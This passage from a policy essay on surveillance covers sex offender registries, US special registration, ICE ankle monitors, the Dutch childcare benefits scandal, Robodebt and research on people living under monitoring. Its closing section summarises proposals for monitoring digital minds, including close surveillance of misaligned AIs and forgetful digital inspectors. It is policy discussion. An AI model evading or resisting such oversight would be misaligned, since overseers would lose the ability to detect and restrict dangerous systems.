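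Registering offenders with the police, without publishing their details, had better results. As registries grew, reported attacks on friends, acquaintances and neighbours fell, and attacks by strangers did not rise to replace them. This fits the idea that police were using the registry to watch offenders who lived nearby. It gives some support to Alaska's claim that registration protects the public, but not to the state's public website.

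In the same issue of the journal, however, the economist Amanda Agan found little evidence that registries made people safer. Her paper, *Sex Offender Registries* (2011), used three separate sets of data. She compared rates of sex crime before and after states introduced registries, and reoffending among people released in 1994 into states with and without one. She also checked whether blocks in Washington, D.C. with more registered offenders had more sex crime.

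Kristen Zgoba and Meghan Mitchell later combined eighteen studies, covering about 475,000 people released from custody over twenty-five years, and found no significant effect of registration and notification on reoffending. A meta-analysis is less likely than a single study to be skewed by one unusual data set. But most American registrants are subject to both policies, so the average effect could easily be near zero if police registration reduces reoffending a little and public notification increases it. The measured rate could also hide a reduction in reoffending, because police who know where registrants live may catch more of those who reoffend.

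Neither result favors the American model, in which states publish most of what they collect. The confidential French database in Gardel's case is closer to the registration that Prescott and Rockoff found helpful. But their evidence comes from reported crimes in fifteen states, and nobody has randomly assigned offenders to a public or a confidential registry.

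## Official records of how monitoring programmes grew and erred

Governments rarely run trials before they start monitoring a class of people, so most evidence about the results comes from agency statistics, audits and public inquiries. These records are worse than trials at showing whether monitoring changes behaviour, but they cover longer periods and show what officials did when something went wrong.

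### Special registration, 2002 to 2016

In September 2002, the US government began the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System (NSEERS), the special registration programme upheld in *Rajah v. Mukasey*. By the end of September 2003, according to DHS, officials had called in and registered 83,519 men already in the country and registered another 93,741 people at the border. They had started deportation proceedings against 13,799 people, about one for every six men called in, and detained 2,870.

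Most of these cases concerned immigration violations, such as overstaying a visa. The New York Times reported in June 2003 that officials had linked eleven registered people to terrorism, but no terrorism convictions followed. James Ziglar, who ran the immigration service when the programme began, later said that to his knowledge it had not identified a single terrorist.

Officers checked visas, so they found visa problems. They also saw only men who were willing to report, and a terrorist had an obvious reason to stay away. Registration may have deterred terrorists from coming or given investigators useful records, and a count of convictions would miss both benefits. Even so, DHS soon scaled the programme back. It suspended the yearly re-registration requirement in December 2003 and removed every country from the list in April 2011. Special registration ended partly because the government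 was by then using automated systems to collect much the same information from nearly all foreign visitors, not only those from the listed countries.

DHS had removed every country from the list but kept the rules, so a later administration could have restarted the programme by naming countries again. In 2012 the department's inspector general recommended ending it completely. DHS deleted the rules in December 2016, a month before Donald Trump first took office. Photographs had recently shown Kris Kobach, who had helped design the programme, going into a meeting with Trump carrying a proposal to revive it. The broader registration statute remained, and DHS later used it as the basis for a rule finalised in 2026.

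### ICE's phone app and ankle monitors

In 2004, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports people, started Alternatives to Detention, in which a contractor tracks people who live at home while their cases continue. Hankinson (2025), a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, described the programme's origins to Congress in *Leveraging Technology to Strengthen Immigration Enforcement*. Inspectors had reported in 2003 that officials had removed only 13 per cent of people who had final deportation orders and were not in detention. The main contractor has been BI Incorporated, which the private prison company GEO Group bought in 2011.

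Enrolment in ICE's monitoring programme rose from about 49,000 in the 2015 financial year to about 180,000 in 2019, then halved in 2020. It peaked at 378,000 under President Biden, according to The Washington Post's *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors*, and had fallen to about 187,000 by February 2025. Nearly eight million people were then living outside detention with open cases or deportation orders, so ICE was monitoring roughly one in forty of them. The programme was not formally a surveillance tier, because officers chose whom to enrol and how closely to watch each person. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that ICE did not make sure officers reviewed people's supervision as its policy required.

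Biden's officials relied mainly on SmartLINK, a phone app that checks a person's face and location when they report in. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, reports in *ICE Increases Use of GPS Monitoring for Immigrants in Alternatives to Detention* (2024) that the number of people using the app fell from nearly 300,000 in December 2022 to fewer than 160,000 by March 2024. Over the nine months to March 2024, the number of people on ankle monitors rose from about 4,000 to 17,796, so the return to ankle monitors began before Trump's second term.

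ICE's published counts are not always reliable. In May 2023 they showed 183,000 people on ankle monitors, although most people enrolled had been using the app a week earlier. Prison Legal News found this nearly impossible to believe and suspected that ICE had repeated figures from its contractor. Total enrolment had barely changed, so somebody may have swapped the figures for ankle monitors and the app. The mistake was easy to spot because it was so large, and a smaller one might have gone unnoticed.

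In a memo on 9 June 2025, Dawnisha Helland, a senior ICE official, told staff how to handle people in the Alternatives to Detention programme who came to report and were not arrested. Officers should put them on GPS ankle monitors "whenever possible" and require them to report more often. Pregnant women would wear a wrist tracker. She also told officers not to release people under supervision without some form of tracking technology, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE expands use of ankle monitors for immigrants in Alternatives to Detention*. ICE did not publish the memo, and two nonprofits sued to obtain it after the agency failed to act on their records request, Law360 reported.

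*Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors* (Kocher, 2026) reports that ICE had 20,012 people on ankle monitors at the first count of Trump's second term and 53,192 on 11 July 2026. Total enrolment in ICE's monitoring programme stayed roughly the same, so the agency was watching a similar number of people much more closely. Later that month, DHS ordered hundreds of Haitians in Ohio to report to an office in Cincinnati with their immigration papers, and many left wearing a monitor. They had been in the country lawfully under Temporary Protected Status, which the government was ending for Haitians.

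### Whether monitors improve compliance

ICE defends ankle monitors as a way to make people comply with immigration law, and says officers still decide case by case. DHS adds that the monitors track people more accurately than the app. That must be true, since the app records a location only when someone checks in. But more accurate tracking does not necessarily make people more likely to attend court or leave when ordered to.

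The American Immigration Council, which supports immigrants' rights, found that 83 per cent of people outside immigration detention attended all their court hearings between 2008 and 2018, although ICE was monitoring only a small share of them. The Government Accountability Office found a higher rate, 99 per cent, among people in ICE's monitoring programme whose attendance the contractor tracked. But the contractor tracked only 39 per cent of participants, and ICE usually dropped people from the programme before their cases ended.

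Hankinson cites a leaked ICE draft from 2020 that reports much worse results. Of 47,905 people whom ICE monitored until their cases ended, 40,300 (84 per cent) absconded. He concludes that the government should detain more people and monitor those it releases until their cases end. The high attendance figures and the high absconding figure may both be right, because people have a reason to go to court while they might win and to disappear once they have lost.

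None of these figures isolates the effect of an ankle monitor. About 70 per cent of the people who absconded from the programme between late 2014 and 2020 had been assigned one, but officers may have chosen monitors for the people they trusted least. To measure the effect, ICE would need to compare similar people on monitors and on the app, ideally assigned by lottery, and it had enough people on each to do so.

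The memo also changed what people could gain by complying. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office found that ICE moved people who followed the rules to lighter supervision. By July 2025, immigrants and their lawyers were telling The Washington Post that officers were moving fully compliant people to stricter tracking with little explanation. If good conduct no longer earns lighter supervision, people lose an important reason to cooperate.

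### The contractor's revenue

GEO earns more from an ankle monitor than from the app. Hankinson gives daily prices of $2.75 for the monitor and $1 for the app, a difference of about $640 per person each year. At those prices, the extra 33,000 people on monitors since early 2025 would bring GEO about $21 million more a year if they had all switched from the app. That is a modest sum for a federal programme. Monitoring is also still far cheaper than detention, which ICE says costs about $150 a day, compared with $8 for Alternatives to Detention as a whole.

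BI won a new contract in September 2025 with an initial value of $1.02 billion. Scripps News' *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* (2026) reported that ICE had committed $228.5 million of that a year later. Bloomberg's *GEO Group Sees Ankle Monitor Growth in Trump Immigration Push* (2025) reported that monitoring was GEO's highest-margin business and that the company had told investors the number of people under electronic monitoring would rise from 181,000 to 465,000 within two years. Growth on that scale had not begun by the following summer, but more expensive devices had raised GEO's income.

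GEO Group's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports company-wide revenue of $761.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $682.3 million a year earlier. Only part of this came from monitoring. GEO also runs detention centres and deportation flights, and it won more than $800 million in business from ICE in 2025, much of it for detention, according to Bloomberg's *ICE Bounty Hunting Aided by Geo Group’s Surveillance Work* (2026).

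A lawyer from one of the groups suing ICE told Scripps News that GEO's profits were the real reason for the policy. DHS denies that money was a factor. GEO does have close ties to the government. NPR's *Private prisons announce $1.4 billion in revenue as immigration detentions climb* (2026) reported that ICE's acting director, David Venturella, was a former GEO executive, though he told lawmakers that he had sold his shares. These ties are a good reason to audit the contract, but they do not prove why ICE wrote the memo.

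DHS's reply to Scripps News suggests another possible motive. A spokesman said anyone worried about wearing a monitor should accept $3,000 and a free flight home. If officials want people to leave the country, a monitor that makes daily life unpleasant may serve that purpose even if it doesn't improve court attendance.

### *M.O. v. Helland*

Judges had already ruled against ICE in individual cases. An immigration judge ordered a man known as N.N. released on bond with no other conditions, but ICE then put him on an ankle monitor. According to RFK Human Rights, he had to lie still for 30 to 50 minutes a day while it charged. In November 2025 a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that the monitor violated his right to due process. Another judge in the state ruled in January 2026 that ICE had acted without legal authority in a similar case, according to a brief on Habeas Dockets. Both decisions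 relied on a bond order that did not mention a monitor, so they are less useful to people released by ICE rather than by a judge.

*M.O. v. Helland*, filed as a class action in federal court in Washington on 26 June 2026, challenges the memo. Most of the plaintiffs are working mothers. Their lawyers, who include the Amica Center for Immigrant Rights (2026), say ICE has used monitors even on people it had already judged neither dangerous nor likely to flee. They argue that immigration law and ICE's regulations require officers to assess each person, and that the policy violates due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

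The plaintiffs want the court to strike down the policy and make ICE return to individual decisions. They are not asking the court to forbid ankle monitors altogether. ICE's statement that officers still have discretion is therefore central to the dispute, and the rise in the numbers since June 2025 makes that statement harder to believe. The case was still pending in late September 2026, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists no ruling.

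### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and later checks whether parents were entitled to it. In 2013, after reports that criminals had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits, politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. The administration began using a risk model trained on applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored each application, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones without being able to see why those had scored high.

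The model considered, among other things, whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Residence status was relevant because a foreign parent must live in the country lawfully to receive the benefit, but many foreigners qualify. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using nationality in the model was discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the administration still held records of second nationalities for about 1.4 million people, which it no longer had a reason to keep.

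Human investigators also used nationality to decide whom to check. According to Amnesty, officials who suspected somewhat more than a hundred Ghanaian nationals of fraud asked for data on about 6,000 Ghanaian applicants. Apparent cheating by some members of a group became a reason to check the rest, much as it had under the Criminal Tribes Act. *SyRI*, the fraud detection system that a Dutch court stopped in 2020, was a separate programme.

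The model affected which families officials checked, but a harsh repayment rule caused much of the harm. For example, a family might owe €2,000 of a €12,000 annual childcare bill, with the benefit covering the other €10,000. If the parents could prove they had paid only €1,900, the administration could demand the whole €10,000 back. It also treated many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent wrongdoers and refused them affordable repayment plans. Some lost their homes or jobs, and many had immigrant backgrounds.

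The government has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,600 children from affected families whom the authorities had placed in care. Families in financial trouble are more likely to be involved with child protection anyway, so the scandal did not necessarily cause all those placements. A 2022 comparison with similar families did not find that the false accusations had made such measures more likely.

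Officials were warned more than once. In 2017 the national ombudsman examined an investigation that had affected 232 families and recommended compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, also advised that these parents should get their money back. Her superiors did not act, and her memo became public only in 2020. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and changed its interpretation only in October 2019.

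Persistent work by journalists and two members of parliament led to a parliamentary inquiry, which published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. The report blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself for violating basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, though its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election. Each recognised victim was entitled to at least €30,000, and the expected cost of compensation rose from about €500 million to more than €5 billion by 2022. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that something similar could happen again.

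### Robodebt in Australia

The Australian government used its Robodebt scheme, which ran on a large scale from 2016 to 2019, to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Officials had compared welfare and tax records for years before that, but staff had checked possible overpayments by hand, about 20,000 a year. After the government automated most of the process, it started about 20,000 reviews a week at the scheme's peak.

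Australian welfare payments depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total, which the system divided evenly across the fortnights. That works for someone with a steady wage, but many people claim benefits because their income is not steady.

Suppose a woman has no work for the first thirteen fortnights of the year and correctly receives A$500 in each. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining thirteen. Averaging spreads her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. Under a simplified version of the real rules, benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, so the system calculates that she should have received only A$50 a fortnight. It reports an overpayment of A$450 for each of thirteen fortnights,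 or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

Deanna Amato, from Melbourne, learned of her supposed debt when the government took her tax refund of about A$1,700. It said she owed A$2,754, including a penalty, for a period several years earlier when she was a student. After she sued, officials obtained her actual pay records and reduced the debt to almost nothing. The government had always had the power to obtain such records, but it had usually left people to disprove its averaged income figures themselves, sometimes with payslips from employers that no longer existed.

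In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in Amato's case that it had no lawful basis for her welfare debt, because her average income could not show what she had earned in a given fortnight. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, had reached much the same conclusion in several 2017 decisions. The government did not appeal those decisions or stop the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not easily learn that someone had won. The government eventually gave up about A$1.7 billion in debts against more than 400,000 people, including roughly A$750 million it had already collected.

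A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it would probably need new legislation, and that officials later misled the ombudsman investigating it. She also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, allowed his colleagues to be misled about its legality. Morrison rejected that finding. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

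The government had expected to save more than A$4 billion. The commission put actual savings at about A$406 million and costs at A$971 million. The government had also settled a class action for A$112 million, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

### The four programmes compared

| Programme | Growth | Main error | Correction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special registration | 177,260 people registered in about a year | Looked for terrorists among men willing to report | Stopped in 2011; rules deleted in 2016 | 13,799 people put into deportation proceedings |
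| ICE ankle monitors | 20,012 people in early 2025; 53,192 in July 2026 | Alleged lack of individual assessment | Some individual rulings; class action pending | $228.5 million committed in the new contract's first year, for all forms of monitoring |
| Dutch childcare checks | More than 30,000 recognised victims | Nationality in the risk model; repayment of whole benefits | Court reversal in 2019; inquiry in 2020 | More than €5 billion in expected compensation |
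| Robodebt | From about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 a week | Averaged yearly income | Government concession in court in 2019 | A$565 million more than it saved, before the 2025 settlement |

Officials expanded all four programmes largely by administrative decision. ICE needed only an internal memo, and Australia went ahead with Robodebt despite legal advice that it needed a new law. Courts can eventually correct such decisions, but the programmes grew much faster than cases moved through the courts. Robodebt ran for more than two years after Carney's first rulings against it.

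The Dutch and Australian errors could spread because officials applied the same rule to everyone and expected individuals to prove them wrong. This approach costs the government little unless it has to pay the money back. A caseworker working by hand would have made the averaging mistake far less often, and might have noticed that a claimant had been unemployed for half the year.

The official response also seems to depend on who was harmed. Many victims in Australia and the Netherlands were citizens who could vote, and both countries held inquiries with power to question ministers. The men in special registration were foreign visitors, and many of the people on ICE's monitors are or were too. Neither programme has had an inquiry on that scale. Two American cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they fit Justice Jackson's concern about burdens that fall on people without political power.

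These four programmes are also an unusual sample. Inquiries and class actions happen when enough people complain, so a monitoring programme that runs without trouble is unlikely to lead to a long report. Counting only the scandals would therefore make monitoring look more error-prone than it is.

Mistakes can also stay hidden when the people affected don't complain. Amato's debt came to light because she found a lawyer, but many people with similar debts paid. A programme that makes small errors, or mainly affects people who are afraid to complain, may never attract an inquiry. Routine reporting, such as the independent review planned for Britain's new bank checks, would help with both problems because it should produce a public record even if nobody sues.

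## Interviews and surveys on living under closer watch

People who are afraid to complain seldom appear in official records, but some of them will talk to a researcher. The political scientist John Gilliom studied mothers on welfare in south-eastern Ohio, an Appalachian region with some of the state's poorest counties. His article *Everyday Surveillance, Everyday Resistance* draws on interviews from 1994 and 1995 with 48 mothers, along with caseworkers and welfare officials. He developed its argument in a book, *Overseers of the Poor* (2001).

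### Hidden earnings in Appalachian Ohio

Ohio used a computer system that compared what mothers on welfare reported with wage, tax and other government records. Beyond some small allowances, a mother's benefit fell by roughly a dollar for every dollar she earned, and the benefit alone was rarely enough to live on. Many mothers therefore babysat, cleaned houses or cut hair for cash without reporting the income. Some also kept quiet about money from a boyfriend or relative. Cash was safer than a regular wage because the computer could check only recorded payments. The system presumably made informal work more attractive than a regular job, although the state wanted mothers to take regular jobs.

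The mothers found the monitoring degrading, but they seldom described it as a violation of their right to privacy and talked instead about what their children needed. Gilliom concluded that the privacy rights lawyers argue about had little to do with how these women understood their situation. That makes sense for a mother hiding babysitting money, because publicly claiming her rights would invite an investigation that could reveal she had broken a rule. She can still justify hiding the money to herself and her neighbours by saying she needs to feed her children. Barbara James did claim a right to privacy in 1969, but her claim failed.

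Gilliom saw the mothers' evasions as resistance because they brought in money and gave the women some control over their lives. But secret resistance leaves the rules in place. When officials catch a mother, they also gain some evidence that recipients cheat, which they can use to justify closer checks.

Interviews with forty-eight mothers in one region can show why a mother would hide earnings and how she would choose work that the computer could not detect, but not how many American recipients hid earnings. Munger observes in *Poverty, Welfare, and the Affirmative State* that ethnographers have offered a sympathetic view of poor Americans since the Progressive Era. A researcher's sympathy probably helps people admit to breaking rules, though it may also make the researcher slower to doubt their explanations.

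### Three automated systems

Virginia Eubanks, another political scientist, interviewed people affected by newer systems for her book *Automating Inequality* (2018). She studied automated benefit applications in Indiana, a system in Los Angeles that ranked homeless people for housing, and a statistical model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scored reports of child abuse and neglect.

Indiana replaced much of its local casework with call centres and online forms, and often treated a missed appointment or missing document as a failure to cooperate. The state cut off Omega Young's public health insurance after she missed a renewal appointment because she was in hospital with cancer. She won her appeal the day after she died in March 2009.

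The Allegheny model gave each family a score from 1 to 20, using records from public services. Parents who paid for private therapy or drug treatment left fewer records for it to use. Eubanks argued that a parent who asked the county for help therefore added to a file that might later count against her. The county replied that the score only guided the staff who decided which reports to investigate. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that a computer made the decisions, but it does not address the difference in scrutiny between families who use public services and families who can avoid them. Justice Marshall had raised much the same objection in James's case.

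Eubanks chose her cases to illustrate harm, so they do not show how often the systems worked well. She also reported a conversation from 2000 with a mother on welfare, who said that caseworkers could use records from her benefits card to see what she bought. The mother advised Eubanks to pay attention because people like Eubanks would be monitored next.

### Wearing an ankle monitor in Los Angeles

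For *Extended Punishment* (2020), Martinez-Aranda followed 30 immigrants in Los Angeles whom ICE had released from detention with ankle monitors. She interviewed them and observed their lives from June 2015 to March 2017, often going with them to appointments.

Most were so relieved to get out of detention that they hardly thought about the device. Birhan, a former college instructor from Ethiopia, cried when the gate opened. The difficulties came later. Pedro, from Mexico, was applying for a job at the car wash where his cousin worked when his monitor sounded an alarm in front of the owner. He did not get it. His cousin told him that most of the workers had no papers, and the owner was worried about the monitor.

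Rosa lived with her uncle, whose wife was in the country without permission. Staff from the monitoring programme made unannounced visits every week, which frightened people throughout the apartment complex, and her uncle wanted her to leave. ICE had put a monitor only on Rosa, but her aunt and neighbours also risked finding an official at the door. Iowa's judges had already worried about this risk for people who share a home with a parolee.

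The wearers also complained about faulty devices. When a Honduran mother named Maria lost her signal in the shower, her caseworker warned her that "disappearing is a violation". Seventy per cent of the study's participants had their monitoring extended, by between a month and a year. Martinez-Aranda attributes many violations to malfunctions, but interviews cannot show how many. In one of her examples, a woman simply hadn't noticed that her battery was dead.

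Some people considered running away. Fatima was standing outside the monitoring office when her husband phoned to say a friend had heard that officers were arresting people there. A few minutes later a truck picked her up, and she missed her appointment. ICE would record her in its statistics as noncompliant, which is accurate but leaves out the reason. If officers arrest people who report as instructed, others have a reason to stay away.

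Martinez-Aranda found many participants through organisations that support immigrants, and she acted as an advocate for some of them. People who had little trouble with their monitors may have been less likely to contact those organisations. Twenty-five of the 30 participants were women, partly because officials released women more readily than men. Still, everyone in the study preferred the monitor to detention. They were not rejecting the whole programme, which makes their complaints more believable.

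Few immigrants wore monitors at the time, and people often assumed that a wearer was a criminal. Martinez-Aranda notes that immigrant communities later learned otherwise but still feared that the device would attract ICE. With more than 50,000 people on monitors by July 2026, the stigma may have weakened further, but the fear probably has not. *Motherhood under surveillance*, by Sanchez and Juliana R. S., describes the constant pressure that ICE supervision has put on Juliana, a young Venezuelan mother, and her children.

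### Avoiding hospitals, banks and schools

Brayne (2014), in *Surveillance and System Avoidance*, used a national survey of about 15,000 Americans aged 18 to 26 to test whether being watched makes people wary of anyone who keeps records. Nearly a fifth had been stopped and questioned by police, arrested, convicted or jailed. Brayne compared them with the others, adjusting for education, race, drug use, self-reported crimes and many other factors.

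| Outcome | No police or court contact | Some contact | Difference in odds after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went without medical care they thought they needed | 22% | 30% | 31% higher |
| Had no bank account | 26% | 34% | 19% higher |
| Neither studying nor working | 9% | 14% | 31% higher |
| Did no volunteering | Not given | Not given | No significant difference |
| Took no part in a religious group | Not given | Not given | No significant difference |

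The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Increasing the odds by 31 per cent would raise a 22 per cent chance to about 27 per cent, not 30. The percentages in the table therefore differ by more than the adjusted odds imply, and the odds are the more cautious measure.

The last two rows matter to Brayne's argument because hospitals, banks, schools and employers have to keep formal records, whereas choirs and volunteer groups usually do not. If people with police contact avoided record-keeping institutions only because they were less organised or less trusting, they would probably avoid choirs and volunteer groups too.

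Brayne also followed people over time, which removes the influence of personal traits that stay constant. Those who went from no arrest to an arrest, conviction or jail term had 48 per cent higher odds of starting to go without needed care. In a second survey, people with new criminal justice contact had 90 per cent higher odds of no longer having a bank account.

Employers often reject people with criminal records, so a lack of work may reflect exclusion rather than avoidance. Exclusion is less likely to explain missed medical care, since doctors cannot refuse patients for having a record, but something else may have gone wrong in a person's life around the time of the arrest. The survey did not ask people why they had stayed away, and Brayne acknowledges that the data cannot directly test whether fear of surveillance was the cause.

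People with police contact were no less likely to receive food stamps, the main American benefit for buying food. This fits the theory poorly, because welfare offices keep very detailed records. Perhaps people avoid surveillance when they can but accept it when they need food, which would be consistent with what the Ohio mothers told Gilliom.

Brayne's theory drew heavily on Alice Goffman's fieldwork in Philadelphia, where young men avoided hospitals because they believed police checked the names of patients. Critics later disputed the accuracy of some of that work, which makes the survey evidence more valuable. Remster and Kramer (2018), in *Race, space, and surveillance*, used data from the same national survey and found that avoidance was not limited to men of colour. According to The Society Pages, they also found that contact with the justice system made some people more politically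 active.

Most people in these surveys did not belong to a group under heavier surveillance. Many had only been stopped or arrested, and Brayne found no clear pattern of greater avoidance after more serious contact. The effect on people under permanent monitoring could be larger, but the surveys do not measure it.

Brayne proposed barriers between databases so that a parent could take a child to hospital without worrying about the police, and gave the IRS's policy of not sharing data with ICE as an example. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share some taxpayers' addresses with ICE, which led to lawsuits, and people who had given their addresses trusting the earlier policy could not withdraw them.

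### Citizens who gave up benefits

In *Fear and the Safety Net* (2018), the economists Alsan and Yang studied whether the Secure Communities programme led Hispanic citizens to stop claiming benefits they were entitled to, even though the government could not deport them. Under the programme, which began in 2008, ICE checked the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested. More than 90 per cent of the requests to hold people for ICE concerned Hispanic people.

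Counties joined the programme at different times, which created a natural experiment. In each county, Alsan and Yang measured the difference between the change among Hispanic citizens and the change among other residents, then compared it with the same difference in counties that had not yet joined. Suppose food stamp use in a county that had joined rose by three percentage points among white families and by one point among Hispanic families. If use had changed by the same amount for both groups in counties outside the programme, the estimated effect would be a fall of two points. A recession that hurt both groups equally would not affect the estimate.

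They concentrated on households headed by a citizen who had not finished high school:

- The share of Hispanic households receiving food stamps fell by 2.1 percentage points, or about 10 per cent.
- The share receiving Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by 1.6 points, or about 30 per cent.

Black and white households showed no comparable fall in claims. There was also little effect in sanctuary cities, where local officials did not always hold people for ICE. The effect was weaker in places with more Puerto Ricans and Cubans, who faced little or no risk of deportation. Families who had claimed before, and so knew how to apply, also stopped claiming. All of this points to fear, though Alsan and Yang inferred it without interviewing the families.

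A likely reason is that citizens wanted to protect relatives, since reductions were largest where more households included both citizens and non-citizens. But Alsan and Yang got similar results when they left those households out, so citizens who did not live with anyone ICE could deport seem to have been afraid too. In a 2017 survey of Los Angeles County, 37 per cent of residents worried that they, a friend or a relative might be deported. Of those, 80 per cent thought that enrolling in a government health, education or housing programme would increase the risk.

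Frightened people might also have kept their benefits but told interviewers they received none. Alsan and Yang compared the survey with official food stamp records in four states and found that the gap between the two did not widen. A second, smaller survey also showed declines, but they were not statistically significant.

The finding is hard to address under American case law, which mostly concerns whether the government may monitor a particular class. Judges have considered citizens whom officers might mistake for foreigners. But a citizen who gives up food stamps to protect her grandmother has not been searched, stopped or registered, so she would struggle to show a court what the government had done to her.

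### Public support for sex offender registries

Most people have never been in a group singled out for closer surveillance, and many strongly support such surveillance. In 2007 Jill Levenson and colleagues surveyed 193 people in Florida about laws on sex offenders. Nearly three quarters said they would support such laws even without scientific evidence that the laws reduced sexual abuse.

People can easily say this about evidence they have never seen, so other researchers tested the claim. Koon-Magnin (2015), in *Perceptions of and support for sex offender policies*, ran an experiment with two groups of Alabama residents, and support persisted. Campbell and Newheiser (2019), in *Must the Show Go On?*, recruited 997 people online for three experiments. Participants rated their support for registries and for limits on where registrants may live, read evidence that the laws had failed to reduce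 sex crimes, and then rated their support again.

Average support fell by 0.69 standard deviations, a fairly large change for a short text. But it had started so high that it remained 0.46 standard deviations above the middle of the scale. Participants generally found the evidence strong and credible. The results were similar when the researchers answered each person's own reasons for supporting the laws, and when the laws applied to white-collar criminals instead.

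In *Changing the Public’s Crime Control Theater Attitudes*, Krauss, Cook and colleagues showed people videos, some factual and some telling a story. In their first experiment, with 217 people, both kinds reduced support for registries and housing restrictions, but neither changed how effective people thought the laws were. Support must therefore have depended partly on something other than perceived effectiveness, such as sympathy for registrants or a view of what they deserve.

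Criminologists call such laws "crime control theater", meaning policies that appear to control crime but do not. Socia and Harris (2016) connect their appeal to the familiar story of a dangerous stranger and an innocent child. The label may be too dismissive for registries, because researchers have found more promising results for confidential police registration than for public websites. Participants would therefore have had some reason to doubt a simple statement that registries fail. The online volunteers were also not a representative sample of voters.

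Even so, a legislator would have little to gain from proposing repeal. Evidence might soften opposition without producing a majority, and if a former registrant later attacked someone, opponents could blame anyone who had voted for repeal. Michigan's legislature rewrote its law only after losing in court, and kept most of it. But the experiments measured opinions of whole policies, not of letting registrants apply to leave after fifteen years without a new offence. British ministers agreed to allow such applications in 2012, though they disliked the ruling that required it, and kept the register.

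## Proposals for overseeing minds that run on computers

Few writers have asked how the law should monitor digital persons. Those who discuss digital minds mostly ask whether such minds could suffer, what rights they should have or how humans could stay in control of them, and mention surveillance only in passing. Bostrom and Shulman, who were both at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, give it a few paragraphs in "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society". They offered these ideas tentatively and thought it was too early to call for government regulation.

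### Protecting minds inside private computers

Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to see inside private computers mainly to protect the minds there. Someone with suitable hardware could create a digital mind, imprison it, mistreat it, copy it against its will or delete it, and nobody outside would notice. They suggest an equivalent of child protection services for digital minds, and add that pirating software could amount to kidnapping if the software is a person. They also expect ordinary laws, such as minimum wage and gambling laws, to apply inside computers once most people live and work there.

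This kind of monitoring treats the computer's owner as the suspect and is supposed to benefit the mind. The closest human case is the home visit that a New York caseworker wanted to make to Barbara James, partly for her son's sake. An inspector looking for abused minds could also notice that one was planning a crime, and legislators would have to decide whether the inspector could report it.

A second argument would extend oversight to thought. A powerful AI might be able to create conscious beings within its own mind, perhaps by imagining them in enough detail, and then abuse them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". He and Shulman conclude that regulators may need to monitor and restrict harm that happens entirely in an AI's private thoughts. Human law has no close equivalent, because a person who imagines abusing someone does not create a victim by doing so.

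However, the argument depends on what a mind can do, not what it runs on. Copying a woman's brain would not make her imagination more powerful, so her upload presumably could not create a conscious being by daydreaming any more than she could. The upload might still run a second mind on the same computer, but inspectors could check for that without reading her thoughts. The risk of mind crime is therefore a reason to monitor unusually powerful minds and large computers, but a weak reason to monitor the thoughts of every digital mind.

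### Surveillance of dangerous AIs

Bostrom and Shulman also write that some AIs may need close surveillance, though only during some phases of the transition to advanced AI, because they have criminal intentions or are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what people want. But officials may not know which AIs are dangerous until they have examined them, so they could easily start by examining all of them.

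The two authors propose related precautions, such as limits on creating risky AIs, that would last until law enforcement can defend against such AIs. The precautions would have no fixed end date, and the agencies doing the monitoring would probably influence the decision on whether that condition had been met.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that society may owe compensation to AIs it restricts for public safety, even misaligned ones. It could save copies of them and compensate them later, when strict precautions were no longer necessary. Australia and the Netherlands compensated welfare recipients whom officials had wrongly accused. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal is more generous because it would cover restrictions that were justified at the time.

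Human inspectors would struggle to keep up with such minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, estimate that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people. Even at a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience about 2.7 years between daily inspections, so effective inspectors would probably have to be digital too.

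### An inspector that forgets

In Bostrom and Shulman's proposal, a digital inspector would have full access to a private computer, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of everything else, which no police officer can do. Its source code could be public, so that anyone could check how it worked.

A short-lived copy of an uploaded mind could read a secret, answer one question about it and then end, so that it could not reveal the secret later. The idea is credited partly to the economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a society of uploads, or "ems", that can copy themselves cheaply and often make short-lived copies to do a single task.

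The proposal deals well with leaks and with officials keeping data too long, which was Judge Kozinski's main objection to storing Thomas Kincade's DNA profile. It offers less to someone who objects to being searched at all. Its value also depends on the laws the inspector enforces. In Gwalior, members of "criminal tribes" could go to prison for keeping a bicycle, and a forgetful inspector could still have reported everyone who broke that law.

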